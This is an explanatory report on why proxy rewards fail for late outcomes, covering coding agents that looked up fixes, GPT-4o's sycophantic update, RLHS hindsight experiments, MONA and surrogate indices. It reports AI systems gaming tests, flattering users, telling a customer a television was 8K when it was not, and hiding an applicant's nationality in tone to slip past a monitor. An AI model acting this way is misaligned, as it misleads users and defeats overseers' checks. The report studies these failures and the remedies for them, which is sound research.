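| An agent that inspects and tests the program | Write a whole program from a description | The agent sometimes repaired the code before grading it | Score of 23.52, against 21.61 with the same amount of randomly chosen training data |

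The bug-fixing experiment used three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. The agent wrote a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, and the project's tests scored it. An earlier analysis of training attempts found that the agent had looked up the solution in about 4% of them, and that those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. That advantage is enough for RL to reinforce looking up the answer. The team therefore built a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and reduces the reward for suspicious steps, such as opening the original fix on GitHub. Between rounds of training, another agent looked for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list.

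With the monitor, clean passes (those without a detected shortcut) rose from 40.22% to 60.53%, but the total pass rate, including passes with a detected shortcut, fell from about 69% to 61%. A developer who looked only at the test results would have chosen the model that used shortcuts more often. In the unmonitored run, the pass rate stayed high late in training while clean performance dropped sharply, much like the gap between proxy and gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiment. One weakness of this result is that the same monitor was used both in training and to identify clean passes, so any shortcut it missed would count as a success.

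*SpecBench* (2026) checks for overoptimisation with a second set of tests. The agent can see tests of individual features, such as three separate commands in a database, while hidden tests combine those features as a user would. The benchmark calls the difference between the two scores the "reward hacking gap". An agent that struggles to make features work together would also have a gap, even without exploiting the tests, so the gap measures how incomplete the visible tests are as well as how much the agent exploits them.

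Even a patch that passes its tests without exploiting them may not be good enough for a project to accept. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted, without knowing which were which. The maintainers approved 68% of the human patches, so METR scaled the AI results to that baseline. After this adjustment, the approval rate for AI patches was about 24 percentage points below their test pass rate, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's standards, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

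Unlike human developers, the agents couldn't revise their patches after a review, and the newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. But the tests didn't measure most of those standards, so training a model only on the tests would have done little to teach it to meet them.

### From code written to software used

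An accepted patch is only one step towards software that somebody uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more *commits* (recorded changes to a project). They worked on 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases. They also produced about 17 times as many lines of code.

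Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including the Apple and Google app stores. The number of new apps rose overall, though by different amounts in each marketplace, but their total use in the first three months after launch, measured by downloads or ratings, didn't rise in any marketplace. This may be because the new apps are poor or because people need longer to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study leaves out software that companies build for internal use. Because it is observational, its estimates also depend on how well the researchers matched the developers.

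They attribute the difference between commits and releases to people still having to review changes and manage releases, rather than to gaming. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and this human work, so having much more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. As a simplified illustration, suppose code and human effort have equal weight in a single stage of production. At that elasticity, 2.8 times as much code with the same human effort gives only about 24% more output, and unlimited code gives 26%.

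A proxy can stop working without anyone exploiting it. When people wrote all the code, a developer who made twice as many commits had probably also done more reviewing and planning, so the number of commits was some indication of how much software got finished. AI made commits much easier to produce but left the other work largely as it was. A firm that rewarded its teams for commits would now mainly be rewarding the part of the job that has become easy.

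### When is a proxy good enough?

An imperfect proxy is often good enough. Light selection rarely gets near the peak of the curve. Choosing the best of four answers gives a $d$ of only 0.8, and with the coefficients from the overshoot calculation, that captures 64% of the largest possible gain. A proxy with many errors can also be good enough if the errors fall on answers that the model rarely gives or that score below its average. And if the ground truth arrives quickly compared with the speed of training, the developer can stop using the proxy or repair it before it does much harm.

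These conditions depend on the model and the amount of training as well as on the proxy, so a proxy can be good enough for one run and fail in the next. The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as models get stronger. The evidence is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same distance as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, so overoptimisation didn't start sooner in the larger model. But unlike the coding agents, neither model could look up answers or edit tests.

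A developer has to test whether a proxy is good enough by comparing it with the ground truth for a model trained as hard as the final one will be. A proxy that closely agrees with the outcome on ordinary answers may not agree with it on the unusual answers that heavy training produces. For code, maintainers can review a sample of the trained model's patches soon after it writes them. For market theses, an analyst's ratings may well be good enough to choose the best of four, but a developer who trained a model on those ratings would have to wait five years to learn whether the theses had got better or worse.

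## Can a person's judgment now stand in for the outcome later?

No program can check most of a language model's answers, so developers ask people to judge them instead. A person can usually say within minutes which of two answers is better, without first defining what a good answer is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns many such comparisons into a reward.

People judge well when everything that matters is in front of them, as with the clarity of a summary. But an analyst who rates a thesis about battery recycling today can only rate how it looks before anyone knows what happens to the industry. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express the problem mathematically. In simplified form, a person's approval of an answer $y$ measures

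$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(y)}[U(s)]$$

where $U(s)$ is how well things turn out for the person if the world is in state $s$, and $b(y)$ is what the person believes about the world after reading the answer. An answer can raise approval by leading the person to a better decision. It can also raise approval by making them too optimistic about a bad one, and training on approval rewards both.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

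On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this kind of unjustified agreement *sycophancy*.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Each change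 had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI didn't break down their effects, so the episode doesn't prove that these ratings alone make a model sycophantic.

OpenAI had tested the update in three ways. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It relied on the offline evaluations and the A/B test and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

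The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it measured thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and usage, which shared much of the new reward's weakness. More users would have made the result more precise without correcting that weakness.

By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI made the correction within five days because the flattery was obvious to many users. Advice that sounded sensible but worked out badly a year later would have been much harder to notice.

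OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It said it was revising how it used feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In its second explanation, on 2 May, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good, and planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

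OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares more about whether users have done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. The company also looks at whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. A monthly return takes longer to observe than a thumbs-up, but it is still a proxy, because people also return to products they have become dependent on.

### Rating an answer after seeing its consequences

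Liang and colleagues tried collecting the rating after the consequences, which they simulated to avoid the wait. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their main experiment, a chatbot helped a customer choose among three products. The chatbot could see a table of prices and eight features for each product. The customer could see at most the prices and had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television.

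A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer. It talked to two shops' chatbots, decided what to buy and said which shop's service it preferred. The researchers compared three conditions. With immediate feedback, the customer gave its preference before learning how the purchase turned out. With partial hindsight, it first learned something about the outcome, such as whether the product met its requirement. With "oracle" hindsight, it first learned everything about the outcome.

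The researchers also computed a true utility for each purchase, which was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. In one example, two 8K televisions cost $1,860 and $1,438, so buying the cheaper one scored 1 and buying the other scored 0.77. A third cost $1,010, with no resolution listed. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the third television was 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended the $1,438 model.

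Training a Llama 2 7B chatbot on immediate feedback with a standard RL method produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71, meaning customers would have done better to buy nothing. Using partial hindsight instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18. In tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice, training on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction while reducing utility.

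Liang and colleagues then tested two finished chatbots, based on Llama 3 8B, on 200 people. Each person made one imaginary purchase with one of the chatbots, rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether the product met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used that choice to measure regret.

| Result with human customers | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with partial hindsight |
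|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same ratings at first, although one led people to make much worse purchases. A company that collected ratings only at the end of each conversation would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

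A language model provided all the feedback for training, so people took part only in testing. To check the model's preferences against human judgment, Liang and colleagues showed each of ten scenarios to 30 people, and the model agreed with the majority every time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement. If the true agreement rate were 75%, ten matches out of ten would still occur about 6% of the time.

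### When the simulated future is wrong

Simulated hindsight helps only if the simulation is good enough. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes do less damage than a customer's mistaken expectations, because the chatbot can't cause the simulator's mistakes. A chatbot can persuade a customer that a television is 8K, but if the simulator never sees the conversation, the chatbot can't change what the simulator reports after the purchase. Training therefore doesn't reward the chatbot for misleading the customer. When the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

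This argument addresses manipulation, but the simulator could still have ordinary biases. Suppose it gives the battery recycling industry a 60% chance of growing when the true chance is 40%. Optimistic theses about the industry would be right in most simulated futures, so training would make the model more optimistic. Running more simulations would make the signal more consistent without correcting the error.

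The shopping experiment provides little evidence about this risk because its outcomes were easy to simulate. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a fact in a table, whereas simulating the industry in 2031 requires the same forecast the investor wanted. Liang and colleagues themselves expect a simple simulation to be inadequate for long processes with many stages.

The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. Suppose each step into the future counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, and the reward at each step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after $N$ steps can misstate the difference in value between two policies by up to

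$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

The largest possible difference is the same expression without $\gamma^{N+1}$. If a step is a day and $\gamma$ is 0.99, 30 days of hindsight can miss up to 73% of that difference, and reducing the share missed to 5% takes nearly 300 days. A developer who used real outcomes would have to wait that long for each rating.

### Approving each step in advance

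Showing outcomes to the rater creates a different problem if the AI system can influence how those outcomes look. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes keeping later outcomes out of the reward.

Ordinary RL favours an action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ according to its own reward plus the rewards expected from everything that follows:

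$$r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k>t} \gamma^{k-t}\, r(s_k,a_k)\right]$$

MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's forecast:

$$r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

The system takes a step, such as writing a plan. An overseer (a person or another model) estimates how useful that step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what follows. This estimate is $r^A$, and $r^I is any reward the step earns immediately. Training uses their sum to adjust only how the system takes that step. The same process repeats for each later step, so later rewards don't affect how the system learns to take earlier ones.

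The overseer's estimate can arrive long before the outcome, so MONA could help with slow tasks, though Farquhar and colleagues designed it to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*. This happens when a system uses one step to set up an undeserved reward at a later one. They compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods.

In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so a trivial program could pass them. Under MONA, the program's score did not affect how the model learned to write tests. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests than the ordinary RL model did, but higher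 on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had told the model to start out as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so it is hard to tell how large the gain would be in normal coding.

The second environment used invented loan applications. The applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, but whether their income exceeded their expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The model had to rewrite each application without the nationality and decide from the rewritten version alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's ratio of debt to income as very low, but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply,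 but the MONA model's didn't change. The MONA model scored about as well as was possible without using nationality.

The third was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole for twice the reward, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's forecasts, agents had to plan further ahead to finish the task, but at some planning distances they still performed well without cheating.

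These results hold only if the overseer doesn't use outcomes. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished each application, and the result replaced the overseer's estimate. The model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, because this influenced the frozen copy's decision.

A drawback of MONA is that training gives the system no reason to learn a strategy that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol. One of its moves looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game how good it was. A system trained with MONA would probably not have learned to make that move. An investor with an unpopular thesis that turned out to be right would face the same problem.

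The method also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. A chatbot that flatters its user in one answer can still earn high approval, and so can a persuasive but wrong market thesis. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, because the risks were still small compared with the possible loss of performance.

They also disagree with Liang and colleagues about hindsight. They accept that it addresses sycophancy but argue that it can bring back multi-step hacking. They would rather combine foresight with other protections against flattery. The better choice probably depends on what the system can influence. A chatbot can't change a television's resolution, so showing the customer the outcome is safe. Rewarding a model that summarises loan applications for the outcome is riskier, because the model can influence the decision that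 produces it.

For a result five years away, both approaches still depend on a forecast, one from a simulator and the other from an overseer.

### Well-being as a late outcome

Personal advice is especially hard to judge right away because a conversation can feel helpful and still leave someone worse off. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who keeps asking about a romantic interest's ambiguous messages. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeated over several weeks, it can stop the person from facing the situation, but a rater who sees one answer at a time would never penalise it.

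Anderson and colleagues don't propose replacing ordinary preference training, which they consider reasonable for tasks such as coding and summarising. They want AI companies to offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term well-being. They describe three possible training signals, in order of cost:

- scores for features of a single answer that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective;
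- a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out;
- comparisons between whole conversations, based on which one the user regrets less later.

Even the cheapest signal needs late outcomes, because researchers have to check that the features they score really do predict well-being.

Critics can reply that long-term measures are noisy, that collecting them encourages surveillance, and that a company shouldn't decide what is good for its users. Noise is the easiest of these problems to solve, at least for evaluation. If a well-being mode raises life satisfaction by a tenth of a standard deviation, a trial with the 80% power and 5% false-alarm rate used earlier needs about $2 \times 2.8^2 / 0.1^2 = 1{,}568$ people in each group. If only one user in ten answers the follow-up survey, the company has to invite about 15,700 per group, which is easy for a service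 with hundreds of millions of users.

Missing answers are a more serious problem. People whose lives went badly after following the advice may be less likely to reply, and a larger survey wouldn't correct for that. The follow-up date could also determine which advice the model learns to give, because someone who leaves an unhappy relationship may be less satisfied after a month and more satisfied after two years.

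Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult and say it should be voluntary and collect as little data as possible. They point out that engagement and retention also affect people's lives, usually without anyone checking how. To avoid paternalism, they would let users choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks with them or challenges them, and let them override its advice. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. They suggest using follow-ups to evaluate models first, and training on follow-ups only where researchers have validated them. That order makes sense because a biased survey does less harm in a report about a model than in a reward the model has learned to exploit.

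### Getting more from scarce experts

Some judgments require an expert, and experts can't rate the hundreds of thousands of answers that a training run may produce. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested ways to use fewer expert ratings. A cheap model grades most of the answers during training. From time to time, the expert reviews a sample of new answers, and the researchers use the reviews to update the grader. Gao and colleagues had analysed this kind of proxy updating in theory.

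The experiments used a stronger language model in place of a human expert. In one, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Each grader started as a copy of the model being trained. Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 ratings, and counted the improvement as 100%.

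| How the grader learned from the expert | Improvement in stories | Improvement in research plans |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't; the researchers only used the expert to decide when to stop | 8% | 39% |
| New grading instructions or examples in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert ratings | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Further training on the expert's written reviews | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

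Changing the grader's instructions helped with stories but not with research plans. Training the grader further worked much better in both cases. The expert's written comments mattered more than its scores. In the story experiment, a grader that learned only from scores led to overoptimisation within 200 steps of each update, whereas one that learned only from comments did as well as one that learned from both. Choosing the answers on which the grader was most uncertain, or disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than choosing at random.

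Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and a language model is probably a more consistent expert than a group of people would be. Of the two successful runs on research plans, even the one that needed fewer expert reviews started with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update. If a human expert needed half an hour per plan, a team of 20 working 40-hour weeks would take about two weeks to write the first set and nearly another week for each update.

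Asking for fewer reviews reduces the expert's work but doesn't make the expert's opinion more accurate. Ye and Benton treated the expert's opinion of a research plan as the ground truth and measured success without running the experiments the plans described.

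## Can early measurements be combined to predict the late outcome?

A developer who can't wait for an outcome and doesn't want to rely on someone's opinion of it can look at past cases where the outcome is already known. If an early measurement predicted the outcome in those cases, it may also predict the effect of a new change. Medical researchers use tumour size as a *surrogate* for survival in this way, because survival data take years to collect.

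### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate can correlate closely with the outcome and still lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about a treatment. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter criterion than correlation. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing whether the patient received the treatment should not help them predict the outcome.

Suppose a treatment changes the surrogate by $\tau_S$, each unit of the surrogate changes the outcome by $\beta$, and the treatment also changes the outcome by $\delta$ through other routes. The total effect is

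$$\beta\tau_S + \delta$$

Researchers who look only at the surrogate see the first term but miss $\delta$, which Prentice's criterion requires to be zero. If $\delta$ is negative and larger in magnitude than the first term, the treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome. This is called the *surrogate paradox*.

The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s. People whose hearts produce many extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors often prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The researchers first gave each patient a drug to check whether it suppressed the extra beats, then randomly assigned those who responded to either the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide, two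 of the drugs tested, had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

The drugs had already suppressed extra beats, the surrogate, in every patient who entered this comparison, so a failure to suppress them can't explain the deaths. The drugs could also cause dangerous heart rhythms, and counting extra beats during the first stage didn't reveal that risk.

Regulators still accept surrogates because waiting for survival data also leads to deaths. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's accelerated approval programme, a company can sell a drug based on a surrogate such as tumour shrinkage, but must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials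 had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). The other 26 weren't all failures, since some trials were unfinished or hadn't measured survival or quality of life. The agency had converted 29 of the 46 (63%) to regular approval, some because of another surrogate result.

### Building an index from past cases

One surrogate may miss part of a treatment's effect, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their method uses two sets of data. An experiment records who received the treatment ($W$ = 1 or 0), their characteristics beforehand ($X$) and their early measurements ($S$), but not the late outcome ($Y$). Past data record $X$, $S$ and $Y$, but not the treatment. From the past data, researchers learn to predict the late outcome:

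$$h(s,x) = E[Y \mid S=s, X=x]$$

The *surrogate index* is a prediction of the late outcome from a combination of early measurements. Researchers calculate it for everyone in the experiment, then subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's.

The difference equals the true effect under three assumptions, which enter one at a time. Let $Y(w)$ be the outcome a person would have under treatment $w$. With random assignment,

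$$\begin{aligned}
E[Y(w)] &= E[Y \mid W=w] \\
&= E\big[E[Y \mid S,X,W=w] \mid W=w\big] \\
&= E\big[E[Y \mid S,X] \mid W=w\big] \\
&= E[h(S,X) \mid W=w]
\end{aligned}$$

The first line requires *no confounding*, meaning that nothing but the treatment separates the treated group from the control group. The second is ordinary averaging. The third uses Prentice's criterion, often called *full mediation* because the treatment's whole effect must pass through the early measurements. The fourth requires *stability across samples*, meaning that the same early measurements must predict the same outcome in the experiment as in the past data.

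Suppose a school district wants to know whether smaller classes will raise graduation rates. An experiment shows that they raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In past data, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each additional point in mathematics and 0.3 percentage points higher for each additional point in reading. The estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points. If smaller classes also improve social skills that the tests don't measure, the estimate doesn't include that benefit.

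Even with full mediation, the index can be wrong if something else affects both the early measurement and the outcome. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives an algebraic example that fits a video service. Let $U$ be a viewer's free time, and let $W$ be 1 with autoplay and 0 without it. This week's viewing is $S = W + U$, and next year's is $Y = S + U$. Autoplay affects next year's viewing only through this week's, and its true effect is 1. But in past data without autoplay, $S = U$ and $Y = 2S$, so the index predicts two extra units next year for every extra unit this week and estimates autoplay's effect as 2. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns of the same overestimation, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops an alternative index for cases with unmeasured confounding.

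Stability fails when a new treatment produces the early signal in a different way. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks on informative adverts predict purchases because interested people click. Clickbait gets clicks without creating interest, so an index built on the older adverts would overstate the sales from clickbait. Adding time spent on the website to the index would help, because people who clicked out of curiosity tend to leave quickly.

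Researchers can't tell from the two data sets whether the assumptions hold, because neither records both the treatment and the late outcome. But they can limit how much a violation would matter. If they are confident that the part of the treatment's effect that bypasses the surrogates is no more than 3 percentage points in either direction, and the other assumptions hold, the index's estimate of the treatment's effect is off by no more than 3 points.

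### The California job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a programme whose late outcomes were already known. In the 1980s, California introduced Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), which helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside County assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers had employment records for the next nine years. The programme raised average quarterly employment over those years by 6.4 percentage points.

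The researchers set aside the late outcomes from Riverside and used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the past data, ignoring who had received the programme there. They tried to recover the Riverside result from the first few quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records. For comparison, they used the average effect so far as a simple forecast.

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
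|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. The simple forecast was nearly double that result because the programme's effect faded. For earnings, the index gave $239 a quarter, and the true figure was $249. Athey and colleagues also report that the index's standard error for employment was 35% smaller than the full experiment's, because the index leaves out random variation in later employment that the early records can't predict.

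The test was somewhat easier than forecasting the distant future because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so a sixth of the outcome was already known. Knowing the full outcome also made it easier to choose six quarters. An official with three quarters of data would have estimated 4.2 points and had no way of knowing that this was too low. When Athey and colleagues checked the assumption using the full data, they found that using three or fewer quarters of data left a large effect of the programme unexplained.

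One proposal is to build a library of indices of early measurements that have matched late results in several studies. If six quarters of employment data predicted the late results of many job-training programmes, officials would have better grounds for using the same data to judge the next one.

### Noisy measurements and small violations

Many early measurements are only imprecise signs of what matters. A shop can't observe a customer's satisfaction, but it can count clicks, page views and purchases. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, show that this noise makes an index understate the effect. If each of $k$ measurements equals the hidden state plus an independent error, ordinary regression recovers this share of the true effect:

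$$\frac{k\sigma_S^2}{k\sigma_S^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

Here $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the hidden state and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, one measurement recovers half the effect, ten recover 91% and thirty recover 97%.

In simulations with several hidden states, Lal and colleagues found that *ridge regression*, which keeps every measurement but discourages large weights, did better than keeping only the measurements that seemed most strongly related to the outcome. Keeping only those measurements worked less well as the number of candidates grew, because more of them looked useful by chance.

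They also returned to the GAIN data with a harder target, employment in the ninth year alone. Ridge estimates were closer to the truth with 32 quarters of data than with 16, and adding earnings and welfare records improved them further. But 32 quarters is eight years, so waiting for that data would save little time. Lal and colleagues also assume that the treatment affects the outcome only through the hidden state. More measurements reduce noise, but they don't help if the treatment works partly through something they don't reflect.

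A small violation of that assumption can seriously bias the estimate without being detected. Chen compared seven estimation methods in simulations and on two public marketing datasets. In one dataset, from an email campaign with 64,000 customers, the index's estimate was biased by about 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. A statistical check for the violation flagged it in only 11% of random splits of the data.

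Larger samples make smaller violations detectable, but they also narrow the confidence intervals, so a smaller bias can leave the true effect outside them. In Chen's main simulation, a range of violations invalidated the intervals but usually went undetected. Increasing the sample from 10,000 people to 100,000 shifted this range towards smaller violations but did not eliminate it. In the other marketing dataset, with 14 million people, the check detected the violation, but the index was still wrong.

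Chen recommends *prediction-powered inference* when some late outcomes have already arrived. In its simplest form, it works like this:

$$\text{predicted effect for everyone} + (\text{actual} - \text{predicted effect for those with outcomes})$$

Suppose the index predicts an effect of 2.0 points overall and 1.9 points among people whose outcomes are already known, but the actual effect in that group was 1.4. The index was 0.5 points too high for them, so the corrected overall estimate is 1.5. The correction works if the people with known outcomes are like everyone else, but early participants may not be. If purchases are rare, there may also be too few to measure the index's error well. In a sample of 30,000 with few purchases, even this method's intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time. The method suits a shop that recruits customers over several weeks and waits two weeks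 for each purchase, but a developer who has just started a five-year experiment can't use it yet because no outcomes have arrived.

### Value functions in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses a similar prediction to score actions before the final result. A chess program learns who won only when the game ends, but it can estimate its chance of winning after every move. Such an estimate is a *value function*, a prediction of the future reward from a given situation:

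$$V^\pi(s) = E\left[\sum_{k \geq 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \,\middle|\, s_t=s\right]$$

The program follows policy $\pi$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The situation $s$ corresponds to the early measurements in a surrogate index, and the sum of future rewards to the late outcome. Training can then score a move at once:

$$r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$$

If a move raises the estimated chance of winning from 50% to 60%, it scores 0.10 even though the game isn't over (with $\gamma = 1$ and no reward before the end). MONA also replaces later rewards with an estimate, but its estimate comes from an overseer's judgment instead of past results.

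A value function depends on assumptions much like those behind the index. Its input must include everything from the past that affects the future. A chess position nearly meets this requirement, but a week of clicks is much less informative about whether a customer will still be subscribing next year. The value function also predicts outcomes under a particular policy, so it becomes outdated when training changes that policy. A chess program can play many more games overnight and learn a new value function from them, but with a five-year outcome, data from the new policy would take five years to arrive.

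Zalando, a large online fashion retailer, uses this kind of estimate to decide discounts. A deep discount sells stock now that might later have sold at a higher price. Decrouez, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opportunity Cost with Stock Lifetime Value*, describe the long-term profit from discount $d$ as

$$p(d) + (\text{stock} - \text{net sales at } d) \times RV$$

where $p(d)$ is the profit during the pricing period and $RV$ is the expected future profit from each unsold item. Like the chess score, this adds an immediate reward to the predicted value of what remains.

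The researchers checked their forecast of future profit against a trial covering 9,705 articles, which ran from 24 July to 6 August 2024. Zalando increased the discounts on slow-selling articles by 20 percentage points. At the end of the two weeks, the method predicted that the discounts would reduce profit over the articles' lifetime. Eighteen months later, realised profit was lower, though the difference was statistically clear only after the researchers limited the influence of extreme values. With that adjustment, the loss was nearly three times the forecast.

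This is weak evidence for the forecast, because profit had already fallen during the test, which would have led to the same conclusion. Decrouez and colleagues found few other tests they could use. They needed tests that showed a clear effect from a change Zalando hadn't adopted afterwards. But the company adopted almost every change with a clear positive result, so the records are least informative about the changes that looked best.

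### Updating the prediction as results arrive

A surrogate index predicts a late outcome at one moment, but information about that outcome often arrives gradually. Spotify, for example, wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be listening to after two months. A new podcast has no 60-day record, and by the time it has one, Spotify may have recommended the wrong shows for weeks. In *Impatient Bandits* (2025), Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues use each day's listening to update an estimate of a show's 60-day result.

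The belief starts from complete listening records for earlier podcasts. These show both how much podcasts differ and how well the first days predict the rest. The method then updates its estimate, and its uncertainty, as new listening data come in. As a simplified example, suppose earlier podcasts averaged 10 days of listening out of 60, with a standard deviation of 4. A new show's first week points to 16 days, and such early predictions have a typical error of 3. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives

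$$\frac{10/4^2 + 16/3^2}{1/4^2 + 1/3^2} \approx 13.8$$

with a remaining standard deviation of 2.4. Later weeks can move this estimate up or down and reduce the uncertainty.

The method chooses a podcast by *Thompson sampling*, which draws one random value from the probability distribution for each show's estimate and recommends the show with the highest draw. Shows with high estimates are recommended often, and shows with uncertain estimates are still recommended sometimes, which lets the system keep learning about the uncertain ones.

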